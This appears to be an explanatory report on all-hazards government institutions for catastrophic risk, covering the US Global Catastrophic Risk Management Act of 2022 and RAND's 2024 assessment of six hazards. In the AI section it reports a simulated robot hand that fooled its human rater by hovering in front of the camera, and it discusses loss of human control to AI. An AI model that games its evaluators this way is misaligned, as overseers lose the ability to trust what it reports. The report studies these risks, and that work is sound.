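# All-hazards government institutions for global catastrophic risk

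## What is an all-hazards institution for catastrophic risk?

An all-hazards institution is a law, office or official process through which a government handles many kinds of danger together, instead of giving each danger its own body. Local disaster management has long worked this way. A county that faces floods, fires and chemical spills usually writes one emergency plan and runs one command post. Some national governments have extended this approach to much larger dangers, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or an accident with a new technology. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the disaster agency inside it, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The United Kingdom publishes a National Risk Register, a list of serious risks that officials score by likelihood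 and impact.

Arrangements like these are still unusual. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found that most governance of the gravest risks addresses one hazard at a time. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies to a biological attack whether it is small or could kill millions, because its remit is defined by the type of weapon. The remit of an all-hazards institution for catastrophic risk is instead defined by the size of the outcome, whatever the cause, so what it covers depends a good deal on how the law describes that size.

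### How large is catastrophic?

Section 821 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale." It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ..." It also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats," with examples: nuclear war, the worst pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental dangers from emerging technologies. Artificial intelligence is not listed separately but falls under emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani note that Congress's criteria for choosing these examples remain unclear.

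The 2022 Act defines threats more loosely than risk. A threat qualifies if it could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure," even if the failure is not worldwide. The definition of "catastrophic incident" is looser still. It covers a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in "an area," so a very bad hurricane could qualify. The distinction matters because the duty to assess risk concerns global catastrophe, while the duty to plan a response concerns catastrophic incidents.

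Academic writers usually define existential risk more broadly than Congress did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, included outcomes in which humanity survives but its potential is permanently and drastically reduced. Sundaram and Mani use a simpler definition, extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, as do Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note from the same UN office. However, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a journal review, notes that the category includes irrecoverable collapse but, for its own purposes, uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk, much as Congress did.

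Suppose a nuclear war left a few hundred million survivors who never rebuilt an industrial society. Most academics in the field would call that an existential catastrophe. Under the 2022 US Act, it is only a global catastrophe. The Act covers both categories, so the difference has little effect on what officials must study, but it does affect estimates of existential risk. If two analysts agree about every scenario, the one who uses the Act's definition will report the same level of existential risk as the one who uses Bostrom's, or a lower one.

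The statute also sets no death toll at which a disaster becomes a global catastrophe. Scholars have proposed several thresholds, including an early and widely used one of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. Many now use a later threshold as shorthand: the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. Some researchers prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, to distinguish catastrophes that have no historical precedent.

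The choice of definition greatly affects which events count. Sundaram and Mani put deaths from COVID-19 at 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million, so the pandemic may have passed the earliest threshold but fell far short of the 10% threshold. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani name the Black Death as one of the few events to have reached 10%. Both they and Stauffer and colleagues call that threshold arbitrary. The wording "significantly harm or set back" is arguably no worse, but it leaves officials to decide for themselves whether another pandemic like COVID-19 would fall within their remit.

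### Two meanings of "all-hazards"

People in this field use "all-hazards" for two different things, and arguments about the approach often slide from one to the other.

"All-hazards" can describe a way of assessing risk. Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank, describe an "integrated assessment" that covers nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and other catastrophic risks in a single study. It is meant to answer questions that no study of a single risk can settle, such as whether the next million dollars would do more good against pandemics or against asteroids. Answering that requires estimating both on the same scale. The result is a document, perhaps with a ranking or a set of probabilities.

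The other meaning concerns what responders have on hand, such as warning systems, shelters, supplies and a chain of command. Under FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), state and local governments were to write one emergency operations plan instead of several separate ones. Two chapters of the guide set out elements that such a plan should address, and another covers the unique aspects of certain hazards, including the regulations that apply to them. In an evacuation, for example, officials need telephones, buses, open roads and somewhere to put people whether a dam has failed or a reactor is leaking, but only the reactor calls for radiation monitors. "Shared capacity" refers to staff, plans, powers and equipment that help against more than one kind of catastrophe. A 2011 presidential directive applied similar thinking to the whole country. According to CNA's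 *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026), the directive called for an "all-hazards" approach and led to a National Preparedness Goal, which defines a set of core capabilities.

A government can assess all hazards together without preparing for them together, and vice versa. A city may have good sirens and a well-drilled command post without having estimated whether an earthquake is more likely than a pandemic. Conversely, the United Nations disaster risk office and the International Science Council maintain a catalog of 302 hazards, which Stauffer and colleagues narrowed to 10 that could escalate worldwide, drawing on a survey of experts that yielded 254 usable responses. This is all-hazards assessment, but it provides no shelters or stockpiles. A national government could publish a similar list and still leave each ministry to prepare alone.

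The "all-hazards" label also doesn't guarantee that every hazard is covered. Stauffer and colleagues noted that the catalog seemed to omit hazards that specialists in global catastrophe often discuss, including those from artificial intelligence. They added AI and climate change separately, as processes that can create or worsen other hazards.

### Five jobs and four forms

An all-hazards institution can have up to five functions. It can assess risks by estimating how likely they are and how much harm they would do. It can plan by settling in advance who does what. It can coordinate the agencies that have the staff and equipment. It can fund preparation, directly or through grants to others. It can also regulate, which here means setting binding rules for people who create a hazard or build where one could strike, such as California's building codes for earthquakes.

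Governments spread these jobs over several forms of institution. The table gives the usual pattern, and exceptions are common.

| Form | Assess | Plan | Coordinate | Fund | Regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Can order an assessment | Can order a plan | Can name who takes part | Can authorize money | Can create the power |
| Coordinating office | Sometimes | Yes | Its main job | Sometimes, through grants | Rarely |
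| Risk register | Its main job | Gives planners scenarios | No | No | No |
| Specialist body | For its own hazard | For its own hazard | Within its field | Sometimes | Often |

Unlike the others, a statute only assigns the work, and it may set a deadline. The 2022 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, assigns the first three jobs by directing DHS and FEMA to assess global catastrophic risk, add a catastrophe strategy to existing federal response plans, and coordinate with many senior officials while doing so.

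A coordinating office typically depends on resources that belong to other agencies. President Jimmy Carter proposed FEMA as an agency of this sort. In *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan*, Carter (1978) told Congress that FEMA's primary task would be to coordinate and plan the emergency use of resources "that have other routine uses," and that the federal government did not need a separate set of skills for the rare occasions when catastrophe occurs. Carter also announced a small White House committee that would sit above the agency and provide advice and oversight. The FEMA director would chair it, and the other members would be senior presidential aides and the budget director.

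Money can give such an office more influence than its formal powers suggest. In the 1970s the federal civil defense agency paid half the cost of state and local programs used for both war and natural disasters, according to the State of Tennessee's *History 1970s*. A register can inform a ministry that a risk is severe, but it can't make the ministry act.

Specialist bodies, such as a nuclear security agency or an institute that tests AI systems, can do all five jobs for one hazard. They usually handle regulation, probably because writing rules for reactors or laboratories takes detailed technical knowledge. They remain in place when a government adopts an all-hazards law, and an all-hazards institution relies heavily on their expertise to assess risks. The 2022 Act, for example, requires DHS and FEMA to consult officials including the head of the US Geological Survey, which studies volcanoes,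 the head of NASA, which tracks asteroids, and the under secretary responsible for nuclear security.

### Where the idea came from

The shared-capacity version of all-hazards grew out of preparations for nuclear war. Roberts recounts in *Disaster and the Politics of Intervention* that the first American emergency preparedness agencies arose from fear of nuclear attack. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic device in 1949, Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which set up a national agency to prepare the public for attack. The act also barred the use of federal money for state and local equipment or personnel. The states had to pay for these themselves, and they turned the programs toward the disasters they were experiencing. Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, found that by 1955 thirty-nine states and the District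 of Columbia allowed civil defense programs to be used for a range of hazards, including natural disasters. In Roberts's account, national leaders tolerated this because it was hard to persuade states and towns to support a program against foreign attack unless it had some everyday use.

The parts of civil defense that suited only nuclear war fared badly. In 1960 Congress heard that thirty-five states and sixty-six cities had built a total of only 1,565 home fallout shelters. The general-purpose parts lasted longer. In 1956 Portland, Oregon, became the first American city to build a second government operations center outside the city. The city council shut down the civil defense program in 1963, after the civil defense office performed poorly in a deadly storm the year before, but the fire and police departments kept the command center and took over the evacuation routes.

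By 1965, many people judged civil defense by how it handled weather disasters. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans that year, the nuclear weapons scientist Edward Teller complained that a city unready for a hurricane could hardly be ready for a nuclear attack. City officials rejected the charge, pointing to the tens of thousands of people they had sheltered. Both sides assumed that civil defense was responsible for dealing with hurricanes.

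The federal government adopted this approach in the 1970s, under heavy pressure from state governors who thought it outdated to separate preparedness for nuclear attack from preparedness for other disasters. President Carter made their view federal doctrine in a message of June 1978. He proposed merging five agencies from four departments into FEMA, on the principle that the warning, communications, evacuation and public education systems meant for a nuclear attack should also be developed, tested and used for major natural and accidental disasters. Carter observed that most state and local governments had already combined these functions on an "all hazard" basis, and said the federal government "can and should follow this lead." He expected the merger to save $10 million to $15 million a year and eliminate about 300 jobs. The Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council would oversee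 the new agency's civil defense work, so that preparation for nuclear attack stayed connected to nuclear strategy.

People have disagreed ever since about whether such a broad mandate is a good idea. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* and Sepasspour (2023), in *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, support it, arguing that catastrophic threats have much in common and that a government that addresses them one at a time will miss measures that work against several. Critics answer that familiar disasters absorb the money and attention meant for rare ones. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* recounts how governors and emergency managers steered civil defense resources toward natural disasters, and Domestic Preparedness' *A Sixth Framework* says war itself is now hard to find on an all-hazards list.

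## What does the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act require?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on December 23, 2022, as a few pages of that year's defense authorization act. It requires DHS and FEMA to assess the gravest risks, write a strategy for catastrophes, test the strategy in an exercise, and report to Congress. The Act gives them no money for the work and almost no new authority. So far, there is clear public evidence only of the assessment, in a report that the research organization RAND published about ten months after the deadline.

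### The assessment and the report

Section 822 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must work with senior designees from nine cabinet departments, including State, Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services. They must also include the national security adviser, the White House science office, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several agencies, such as the National Science Foundation. They can add anyone else they consider appropriate.

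Only DHS and FEMA have a duty to coordinate. The section does not require other agencies to share information, such as the Department of Energy's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and it gives DHS no way to compel them to do so.

Section 823 requires a report to Congress based on this work. The first was due by December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years. It goes to four committees: Homeland Security and Armed Services in the Senate, and Transportation and Armed Services in the House. Among other things, it must contain:

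- expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of the most concerning individual threats
- a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next 10 years, and why
- an explanation of what limits the assessment, and how research, resources or new powers could help
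- proposals for assessing the risk on an ongoing basis, and for any legislation that would help

The law requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible." The 30-year estimate of total risk has no such exception, although it is harder to produce. Suppose experts put the chance of a global catastrophe over 30 years at 3% from pandemics and 2% from nuclear war, but could not agree on a figure for AI. If the first two risks are independent, they combine to about 4.9%. DHS could lawfully leave the AI figure blank, but it would still have to give Congress a total, and a total that left out AI would be too low by an unknown amount. A survey asking experts for their overall estimate would probably satisfy the statute, though Congress might learn little from it about where the risk comes from.

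Ten years is also a long gap between assessments for some of these threats. An assessment of AI written in 2023 would be of little use by 2033, though the chance of a supervolcanic eruption will be much the same. The Act requires proposals for ongoing assessment, which could fill the gap, but it does not oblige anyone to adopt them.

### The strategy and the exercise

Section 824 covers the response to a catastrophe and directs DHS to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal departments combine their resources, and FEMA lists four of them: prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery. Each annex must contain a strategy for the health, safety and general welfare of civilians affected by a catastrophic incident. The strategy must describe how the government would meet people's basic needs and work with states, tribes, companies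 and charities. It must also cover public alerts when the threat is heightened, domestic supplies of critical goods, and agreements with allied countries.

When planning, DHS must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, and that the catastrophe has hit state and local governments just as hard or left them largely unable to function. It must also assume that the military is fighting a war or otherwise can't help much.

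Ordinary federal disaster planning relies on working state governments. FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025), for example, treats evacuation as a state and local responsibility, and when a state requests federal support, FEMA works with its government to decide what help evacuees need. After a nuclear war, there might be no state emergency office to make the request. Section 824's assumptions don't depend on the cause of a disaster, so a strategy built on them would be useful after a nuclear war, a supervolcanic eruption or a very large cyberattack. Section 824 comes closer than any other part of the Act to building shared capacity.

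However, the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annexes. The FEMA administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of DHS adding the annex, and DHS must send Congress a report that includes an after-action review within a year of that exercise. If DHS never adds the annex, neither the exercise nor the report falls due. DHS must also recommend to Congress any extra powers agencies would need to carry out the strategy, but that duty has no deadline either.

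### How the bill changed

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022 as S. 4488. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) gave the President a year to produce the strategy and another 90 days to issue a plan to carry it out. DHS then had a year to hold a national exercise involving most or all of the organizations with a role in the strategy.

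The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs removed those dates in August, when it adopted a substitute from Portman and Alex Padilla that incorporated technical drafting help from agencies, according to its report, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The substitute turned the strategy into annexes with no due date and dropped the separate implementation plan. But it strengthened the bill in one respect, by requiring the assessment every ten years instead of once.

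The version that the committee reported to the full U.S. Senate on December 13 still put the President in charge. It gave the President 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, co-chaired by a senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience. The law enacted ten days later has no such committee. It moves the President's duties to DHS, which must coordinate with most of the officials who would have sat on the interagency committee.

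This probably weakened the institution. One department can't give orders to another, so if the Pentagon declines to help, the Secretary of Homeland Security has to persuade it or appeal to the White House. A committee co-chaired by a presidential representative would have had a more direct route to the White House. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, an article supporting the bill, the Federation of American Scientists also expected the interagency body to ensure that plans were regularly updated and tested, but the enacted law leaves that work to DHS and FEMA.

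The change has some advantages, though. FEMA already manages many of the plans and exercises involved, and Congress can more easily call a cabinet secretary to explain a late report than a member of the President's staff. The proposed committee would have had no budget of its own, and its members all had other jobs, so the Act lost mainly rank rather than staff or money.

The enacted law also omits a report on continuity of government, meaning the arrangements that keep lawful decision-making working after a catastrophe. This is arguably a larger loss. The reported bill gave the President 180 days after the assessment to state whether existing plans could maintain essential national functions through a global catastrophe. The report would also have included a budget proposal, an account of technology gaps, and a plan to involve senior leaders more in exercises. The enacted law's strategy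 for civilians assumes that state governments may have collapsed, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the federal government could still carry out the strategy.

The table gives the other main changes.

| Bill as reported | Act as passed | Effect on the institution's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Intelligence Council are members | Neither is on the list | DHS may invite them, but has no duty to involve the intelligence community's leaders |
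| The chair of the Federal Reserve is a member | Not on the list | The Treasury is the only financial authority named |
| No transportation department | The Secretary of Transportation joins the list | DHS gains a formal link to the department responsible for moving people and supplies |
| The assessment reviews intelligence collection, early warning and detection | No such review | DHS has no mandate to judge other agencies' warning systems |
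| The forecast of rising or falling risk covers 30 years | It covers 10 years | The remit shrinks for slow-moving risks, though the 30-year estimate of total risk remains |
| The assessment is unclassified and the strategy is public, with classified annexes allowed | No clause on publication | DHS can comply without publishing anything, so outsiders have less to hold it to |
| The strategy describes what the President "will" do | It describes what the federal government "should" do | The strategy recommends action instead of committing the President to it |
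| Planners assume that the financial sector may fail | The financial sector is not on the list | Planners may include it but have no explicit instruction to do so |

The Act's loose definition of a threat was also a late change. In the reported bill, a threat had to be able to seriously harm or destroy civilization worldwide, or cause extinction. DHS therefore received a broader remit than the committee had proposed, but was in a weaker position to carry it out.

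### No money, office or penalty

The Act authorizes no money, creates no office or permanent staff, and doesn't allow DHS to regulate anyone, including AI developers and power grid operators. It sets no penalty for missing a deadline, so if the report is late, Congress has only its usual tools, such as hearings and control of the department's budget.

Section 825 sets out the limits in its rules of construction. One rule preserves the FEMA administrator's existing authority over civilian emergencies. Another, which was not in the reported bill, limits the Secretary's new authority under the Act by granting none "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. If the strategy calls for action that the Act does not authorize, DHS has to use another law or ask Congress for a new one.

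The cost of meeting these requirements properly is unclear. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, reviewed the version from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in November 2022. It expected no effect on direct spending, which continues without annual approval, and an effect on revenue of less than $500,000 over ten years. It did not estimate discretionary spending, the money Congress would have to approve each year for staff, analysis and exercises, which would make up nearly all of the cost. The CBO table, which the committee printed in its report, doesn't cover the later text that became law.

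None of this stops DHS from spending money it already has, as it did when it paid for the assessment.

### What DHS and FEMA have done

DHS's science directorate and FEMA requested the assessment from a research center that RAND runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published literature on six hazards and concluded that overall risk had been rising. RAND announced the study in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on October 31, 2024.

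It is less clear whether that study is the report the law requires. RAND published it with a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy, although Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, credited DHS with publishing the first assessment under the Act. Willis and colleagues describe their work as support for the Act's "initial requirements" and as useful for informing FEMA's response. That wording suggests the study was an input to the official report, though DHS could have sent it to Congress under its own cover letter. Searches turn up no public record of a formal delivery to the four committees, but DHS may still have delivered a report, since the Act doesn't require publication.

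The study only partly meets the requirements of section 823. The statute requires a comprehensive list of threats, but Willis and colleagues assess six, using AI and synthetic biology to represent all emerging technologies. They say that probabilities are not their main product because the evidence for several of the risks is too thin. Their list of the tasks they took on from the Act omits the 30-year estimate of total risk. Congress did ask for these figures, though there may be good scientific reasons for the study's choices.

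The study also contains little evidence of the wide consultation that section 822 requires. It relies on unclassified literature, and the serving officials named in its acknowledgements come from DHS, FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services. The acknowledgements also include many unnamed people, so other departments may have taken part.

FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* came out in March 2023, three months after the Act, and has annexes on subjects such as communications and distribution. The evacuation annex followed in 2025. Searches find no published annex containing the strategy that section 824 describes, but one could exist in restricted form, since Congress removed the clause that would have made the strategy public.

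There is no public sign of the required exercise either. FEMA runs a National Level Exercise every two years, under a law that Congress passed in 2006 after Hurricane Katrina. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the recent ones. The 2022 exercise simulated an earthquake and tsunamis in the Pacific Northwest. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii and cyberattacks in Guam that disrupted supplies further. The current exercise began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. It covers the response to critical infrastructure damage from cyberattacks that a transnational terrorist group helped carry out.

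Any of these could count as a catastrophic incident under the Act's loose definition, but the Congressional Research Service's briefing doesn't mention the Act or describe any of them as a test of its strategy. FEMA could meet the duty with a smaller exercise, because the law requires only that the exercise be part of the wider national exercise program. It might struggle to devote a National Level Exercise to global catastrophe on its own initiative, since a National Security Council committee sets priorities that often guide the choice of scenario.

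Even a well-designed exercise helps only if someone acts on the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2020 that FEMA had no formal mechanism for tracking lessons and corrective actions. DHS agreed and has since set up a program to prioritize disaster after-action reports and set deadlines for them. In a 2026 briefing, the Congressional Research Service still warned that the benefits of national exercises "may potentially be lost" without more accountability for recording and applying the results. The briefing does not measure how many lessons FEMA has lost, and outsiders can't measure this either because reports on the results are not public. FEMA's capacity to follow up is also in doubt, as GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warned that staff reductions and a lack of planning may affect the agency's readiness.

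A real emergency can also interrupt preparation for others. FEMA canceled most of the 2020 exercise, which was to focus on cybersecurity, because it was busy responding to COVID-19.

Lessons can also get lost between departments. The Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services run their own large exercises, with many of the same kinds of participants as FEMA's. No rule requires them to coordinate these exercises with FEMA's, and the findings may never be combined. If an Energy Department exercise showed that hospitals would run out of generator fuel within days, FEMA's planners might not account for that in the next national exercise.

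## What did the first US assessment find about nuclear war and AI?

In October 2024, RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center published the study that DHS and FEMA had requested under the 2022 Act. Willis and colleagues found that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, but would probably not cause human extinction. They gave no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe, and treated AI mainly as a technology that makes other dangers worse. They expected the risks from both nuclear war and AI to grow over the next decade.

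### How RAND assessed the risks

Willis and colleagues summarized existing research on six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They found this research through keyword searches of databases and did not survey experts themselves. They discussed severe solar storms, which can damage power grids, only as an example of how to manage a risk.

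For each hazard, the study considers four kinds of consequence:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude
- damage to the ecosystems that people depend on
- disruption of economies and governments
- loss of human capability, such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings

Willis and colleagues considered more than deaths because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments and halt normal life. They also included slow harms, such as AI gradually undermining critical infrastructure. Their idea of catastrophe is therefore broader than one based on a death-toll threshold, which many scholars use.

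Most of the analysis concerns direct effects. The team had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization or whether the survivors could rebuild, so the study is less informative about existential risk than about immediate damage.

The assessment has no single method for estimating likelihood. Scientists can work out rough rates for asteroids and supervolcanoes from astronomy and the geological record, but for nuclear war and AI, the assessment reports other people's forecasts. Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities partly because the evidence was thin. They also thought that comparing such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed, since a 1% chance based on counting craters does not mean the same thing as a 1% chance based on a survey. They preferred to describe step by step how each catastrophe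 could unfold, which can show planners where to intervene.

The first US assessment rated the quality of evidence in words, then placed the hazards on a chart by evidence and geographic reach. The placements are judgments made without a scoring formula, so another team could reasonably draw the chart differently.

### Findings for the six hazards

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
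|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 meters wide: every 100 years. About 300 meters: every 100,000 years. About 3,000 meters: every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear for regional effects, weaker for timing and global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C is likely; warming above 4°C has less than a 1% chance | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
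| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered ones | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Rising |

The natural hazards have the most reliable estimates and the lowest probabilities. At the rate in the table, the chance of a supereruption in the next 30 years is about 0.2%. The chance of being hit in that time by an asteroid 3,000 meters wide, which could devastate the whole world, is about 1 in 330,000.

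Climate change is harder to classify. Willis and colleagues considered a 2°C rise catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. Warming above 4°C could be a global catastrophe, and they warned that existing studies may miss ways climate damage could set off other crises.

The estimates for pandemics depend heavily on the cause. One estimate in the study gives a 1% chance each year of an influenza pandemic that kills nearly 6 million people or more, and less than a 0.02% chance of one as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The RAND team thought human activity could bring a pandemic like COVID-19 every 25 to 50 years, instead of once a century.

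The estimates for engineered pandemics are much higher but rest on less evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. No one can yet reliably predict how well an altered virus would spread. The study forecasts that scientists will overcome many or most such obstacles within about 30 years, which would remove a technical barrier to engineering a pandemic.

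### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is the only one of the six hazards that governments openly threaten to cause, to deter one another. It is also among the best studied. Cold War models often showed that an all-out exchange between the superpowers would quickly kill hundreds of millions of people, and even a fairly limited war could kill tens of millions. The economic loss could reach hundreds of trillions of dollars. Industry may be even more vulnerable than people. A 1960s US analysis found that a 400-megaton strike would kill 25% of the Soviet population and destroy 50% of Soviet industry.

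The largest uncertainty is nuclear winter. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. In some models, even a war between India and Pakistan seriously damages farming over large areas of the world. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise that high and how much light it would block.

Willis and colleagues considered an extreme case in which 50 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, strike each of the 31 cities that had at least 10 million people in 2016. Each city would produce up to 5.2 million metric tons of soot, for a total of up to about 162 million tons. If only 6% of it reached the stratosphere, as one study assumed, fewer than 10 million tons would affect the climate. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs put an estimated 750 million to 2.5 billion tons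 into the stratosphere, far more than even this extreme case would.

They made a similar calculation for radioactive fallout. The physicist Bernard Feld estimated in 1976 that a ground explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 1,000 square miles. Covering all the land on Earth would take about 60,000 such weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most had yields far below a megaton.

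Willis and colleagues concluded that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction unless someone designs and uses an arsenal for that purpose. The study's summary table leaves out this condition and lists human extinction as a possible result of severe ecological damage, so an official who read only the table would get a more alarming finding than the nuclear chapter supports.

The probability of nuclear war is much less certain than its direct effects. The study lists several forecasts without choosing between them. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. If the annual chance stays at 1%, it compounds to about 26% over 30 years and 54% by 2100. The low and high ends of his range give about 9% and 60% over 30 years.

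The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked subject experts and "superforecasters," people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their answers were far lower:

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
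| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The gap exists partly because Hellman estimated the chance of a war, while the institute asked about the chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe. But the subject experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, and their estimates of the chance of extinction still differ by a factor of seven.

Willis and colleagues expected the risk to rise because China was expanding its arsenal, North Korea was building more advanced weapons, and Russia might come to rely more on its nuclear forces. They also warned that New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, was due to expire in February 2026 and might have no replacement.

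Options for limiting the damage from nuclear war include shelters, evacuation, stockpiles of food and medicine, and continuity of government. Several of these would also help in other disasters. But some strategists argue that a country deters war best by staying vulnerable, so a civil defense program that looks like ordinary disaster planning can become part of a dispute over nuclear strategy.

### Artificial intelligence

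In the AI chapter, Willis and colleagues described AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks. They reasoned that AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical force of its own and does harm through the people and machines that act on its output.

The assessment identified two ways AI could lead to a catastrophe. A malicious person could use AI to help cause one, or an AI system could pursue something other than what people wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked the same to the observer. An error like this matters far more if the system helps run a power grid, and engineers may struggle to find it because they can't fully inspect how the system makes decisions.

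The first of the chapter's five pathways to catastrophe is nuclear war. Willis and colleagues thought it least likely that a faulty AI system would set off a weapon that nobody meant to use. They were more concerned that an AI system might falsely report an incoming attack and lead a human commander to retaliate. AI could also lead a government to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it could find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons in a first strike.

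AI could also contribute to a pandemic by helping people design or obtain dangerous pathogens. In a 2022 experiment, researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery system so that it searched for toxic molecules, and it generated candidates for new chemical weapons. An attacker with such a design would still have to make, test and release the agent. A 2023 RAND study found that a language model made errors about which pathogen to choose and how to build a biological weapon.

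AI could also damage the environment. A system that maximizes crop yields might speed up deforestation if nobody has told it to value forests. Willis and colleagues thought AI was about as likely as people to cause a global environmental catastrophe, a chance they said "seems high as it is."

Mistakes or attacks could disrupt critical systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of faulty software, and AI could make similar errors across whole markets. Attackers could corrupt the data a power company uses to train an AI system to detect intrusions. Whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the systems were than on how advanced the AI was.

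The last pathway is human disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI systems more capable than themselves. The team called its likelihood over 100 years unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They described such scenarios as thought exercises.

The chapter reports survey estimates of these risks rather than giving its own. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on, and much depends on how people choose to develop and regulate it. The risks that AI might amplify, such as nuclear war, also lack reliable probabilities. In 2022, 559 machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. An identical survey in 2016 also produced 5%, and a similar one in 2019 produced 2%. In another study, 80 participants, including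 32 with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

It is reasonable not to endorse any of these figures, since a survey measures opinion, but the chapter still contains judgments about likelihood, expressed in words. "No compelling evidence" could describe a chance of 0.1% or 10%, and a planner might prepare very differently for each.

The AI chapter's calm tone fits the views of at least one person who worked on it. In a RAND newsletter, Nidhi Kalra, a member of the AI team, was less worried about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality. Edward Geist, who worked on the nuclear chapter, called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity." Another researcher in the same newsletter took the biological danger more seriously, arguing that a lack of knowledge has held back people who want to start a pandemic and that AI could supply it.

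### Trends, shared causes and management

Willis and colleagues expected overall global catastrophic risk to keep rising, because human activity was increasing four of the six risks. They were least sure about AI. They list its risk as increasing in one table, but caution in the summary that nobody can determine the size of the change with any confidence.

The assessment identified four factors that affect all six hazards: technological change, weak or immature global governance, slow progress in human development, and interactions among the hazards. Governance can't change how often volcanoes erupt, so for natural hazards the first three factors mostly affect how well people prepare and recover. For AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, they can also change how likely a catastrophe is.

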